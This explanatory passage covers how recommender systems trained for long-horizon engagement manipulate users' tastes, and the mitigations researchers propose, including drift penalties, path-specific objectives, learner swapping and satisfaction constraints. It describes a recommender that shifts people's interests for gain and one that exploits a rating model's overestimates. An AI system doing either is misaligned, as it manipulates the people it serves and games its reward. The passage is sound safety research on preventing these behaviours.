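A hypothetical user used to like only cooking, so her original tastes score 1 for cooking and 0 for politics. Her current tastes score 0.6 for cooking and 0.8 for politics, but under random recommendations they would have been 0.8 and 0.6. The system adds the current, original and random-recommendation scores for each topic. Politics gets 0.8 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.4 and cooking gets 0.6 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.4, so the system shows her cooking videos. This is a good result if the feed pushed her into politics, but a poor one if her interest grew because she decided to stand for the local council.

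In this simulation, adding the penalty to the reward reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, leaving it 8% below the unpenalised myopic one. But the penalised long-horizon recommender stayed far closer to the users' starting tastes than any other version. The penalised myopic recommender did less well, and its behaviour was somewhat arbitrary, because a system that looks only one step ahead can't plan to avoid a drift that develops over many steps.

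A real platform can't observe people's tastes, so it would have to estimate them. Carroll and colleagues did this by fitting a model to logged choices, with an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices. When they trained the penalised recommender on this model instead of on the simulated users, the sum of the three scores fell only from 16.1 to 15.5. But the model's estimate for an unpenalised long-horizon recommender was 8.9, when the true score was 6.3. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it understated how far this recommender had shifted people's tastes. Random recommendations are also a questionable standard of what is natural, since they too affect what people come to like.

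### Ignoring gains made through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a different change to the objective. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it, as with political beliefs. The system may affect delicate things but gets no credit for what it gains through them. It scores each action a as

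expected reward if it takes a, with the user's preferences as they would be after a default action.

In the 30-post simulation, this would keep the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts at 0.4 in every calculation. Showing seven right-wing posts would lose 2.1 clicks and gain none, so the recommender would have no reason to show them. Unlike a penalty, the objective doesn't discourage changes that happen for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that hurries to an ice cream before it melts. A normal agent pushes a person off the short path into the river, while theirs takes the long way round. If the person is already in the river by accident, their agent takes the short path.

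They tested three versions in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, with 100 runs each. One froze the users' interests at their starting values, another assumed a simple rule for how interests evolve, and the third calculated how interests would have evolved under random recommendations. All three slowed the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

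The method has several drawbacks. The designer needs a causal model of users and must choose the default. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a permanently frozen model of someone's interests goes out of date when she develops a new interest on her own. The effects are also difficult to estimate beyond a single step. No experiment can measure how a person would behave after a week of new recommendations if the recommendations had not affected her tastes, so the platform has to simulate her behavior, with the usual weaknesses of user simulators.

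Removing the recommender's incentive to change users' interests doesn't stop it from changing them. In this simulation, interest in a topic always grows when the system shows it, and even a random recommender caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their approach is safe only for things that are "stable", meaning unlikely to go wrong unless someone is trying to change them. The approach may also leave habit unchecked. They allowed the recommender to gain from users' loyalty, on the grounds that a good service deserves it, and loyalty kept changing at about the same rate. Item C would still win at a long horizon unless the designers also treated habit as delicate.

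To address the outer loop, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This nearly always restored myopic behaviour in the simple games but did not work well in the news simulation. Farquhar and colleagues found that it slowed the drift at first but later increased it, because the swapping also made the recommender more accurate.

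### Limits on other measures

Designers can also keep the long-horizon objective and set limits on another measure, such as survey ratings or the share of people who say they want to use the app less. This resembles the constrained MDP that Kuaishou's researchers used for watch time, but it sets a minimum for user satisfaction instead of for likes and shares.

Suppose, for illustration, that people rate A at 3.0 out of five, B at 4.2 and C at 2.8, and the platform requires at least 3.5. If the rule applies to every item, only B qualifies, and the system shows B at any γ. If it applies to the average, the system can show B and C equally often and still meet the requirement. At γ = 0.9 it would have a reason to do so, using the goodwill from B to show C.

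A limit based on survey ratings depends on how it is defined and on the data behind it. Few people answer surveys, so a limit that covers every item would need a model to predict most of the ratings. The learner would then gain from recommending items that the model overrates, as with any other predicted reward. Ratings collected right after viewing can also miss harm that builds up slowly. A person may give every video four stars and still regret spending the evening watching, so the survey would also have to ask about the evening as a whole.
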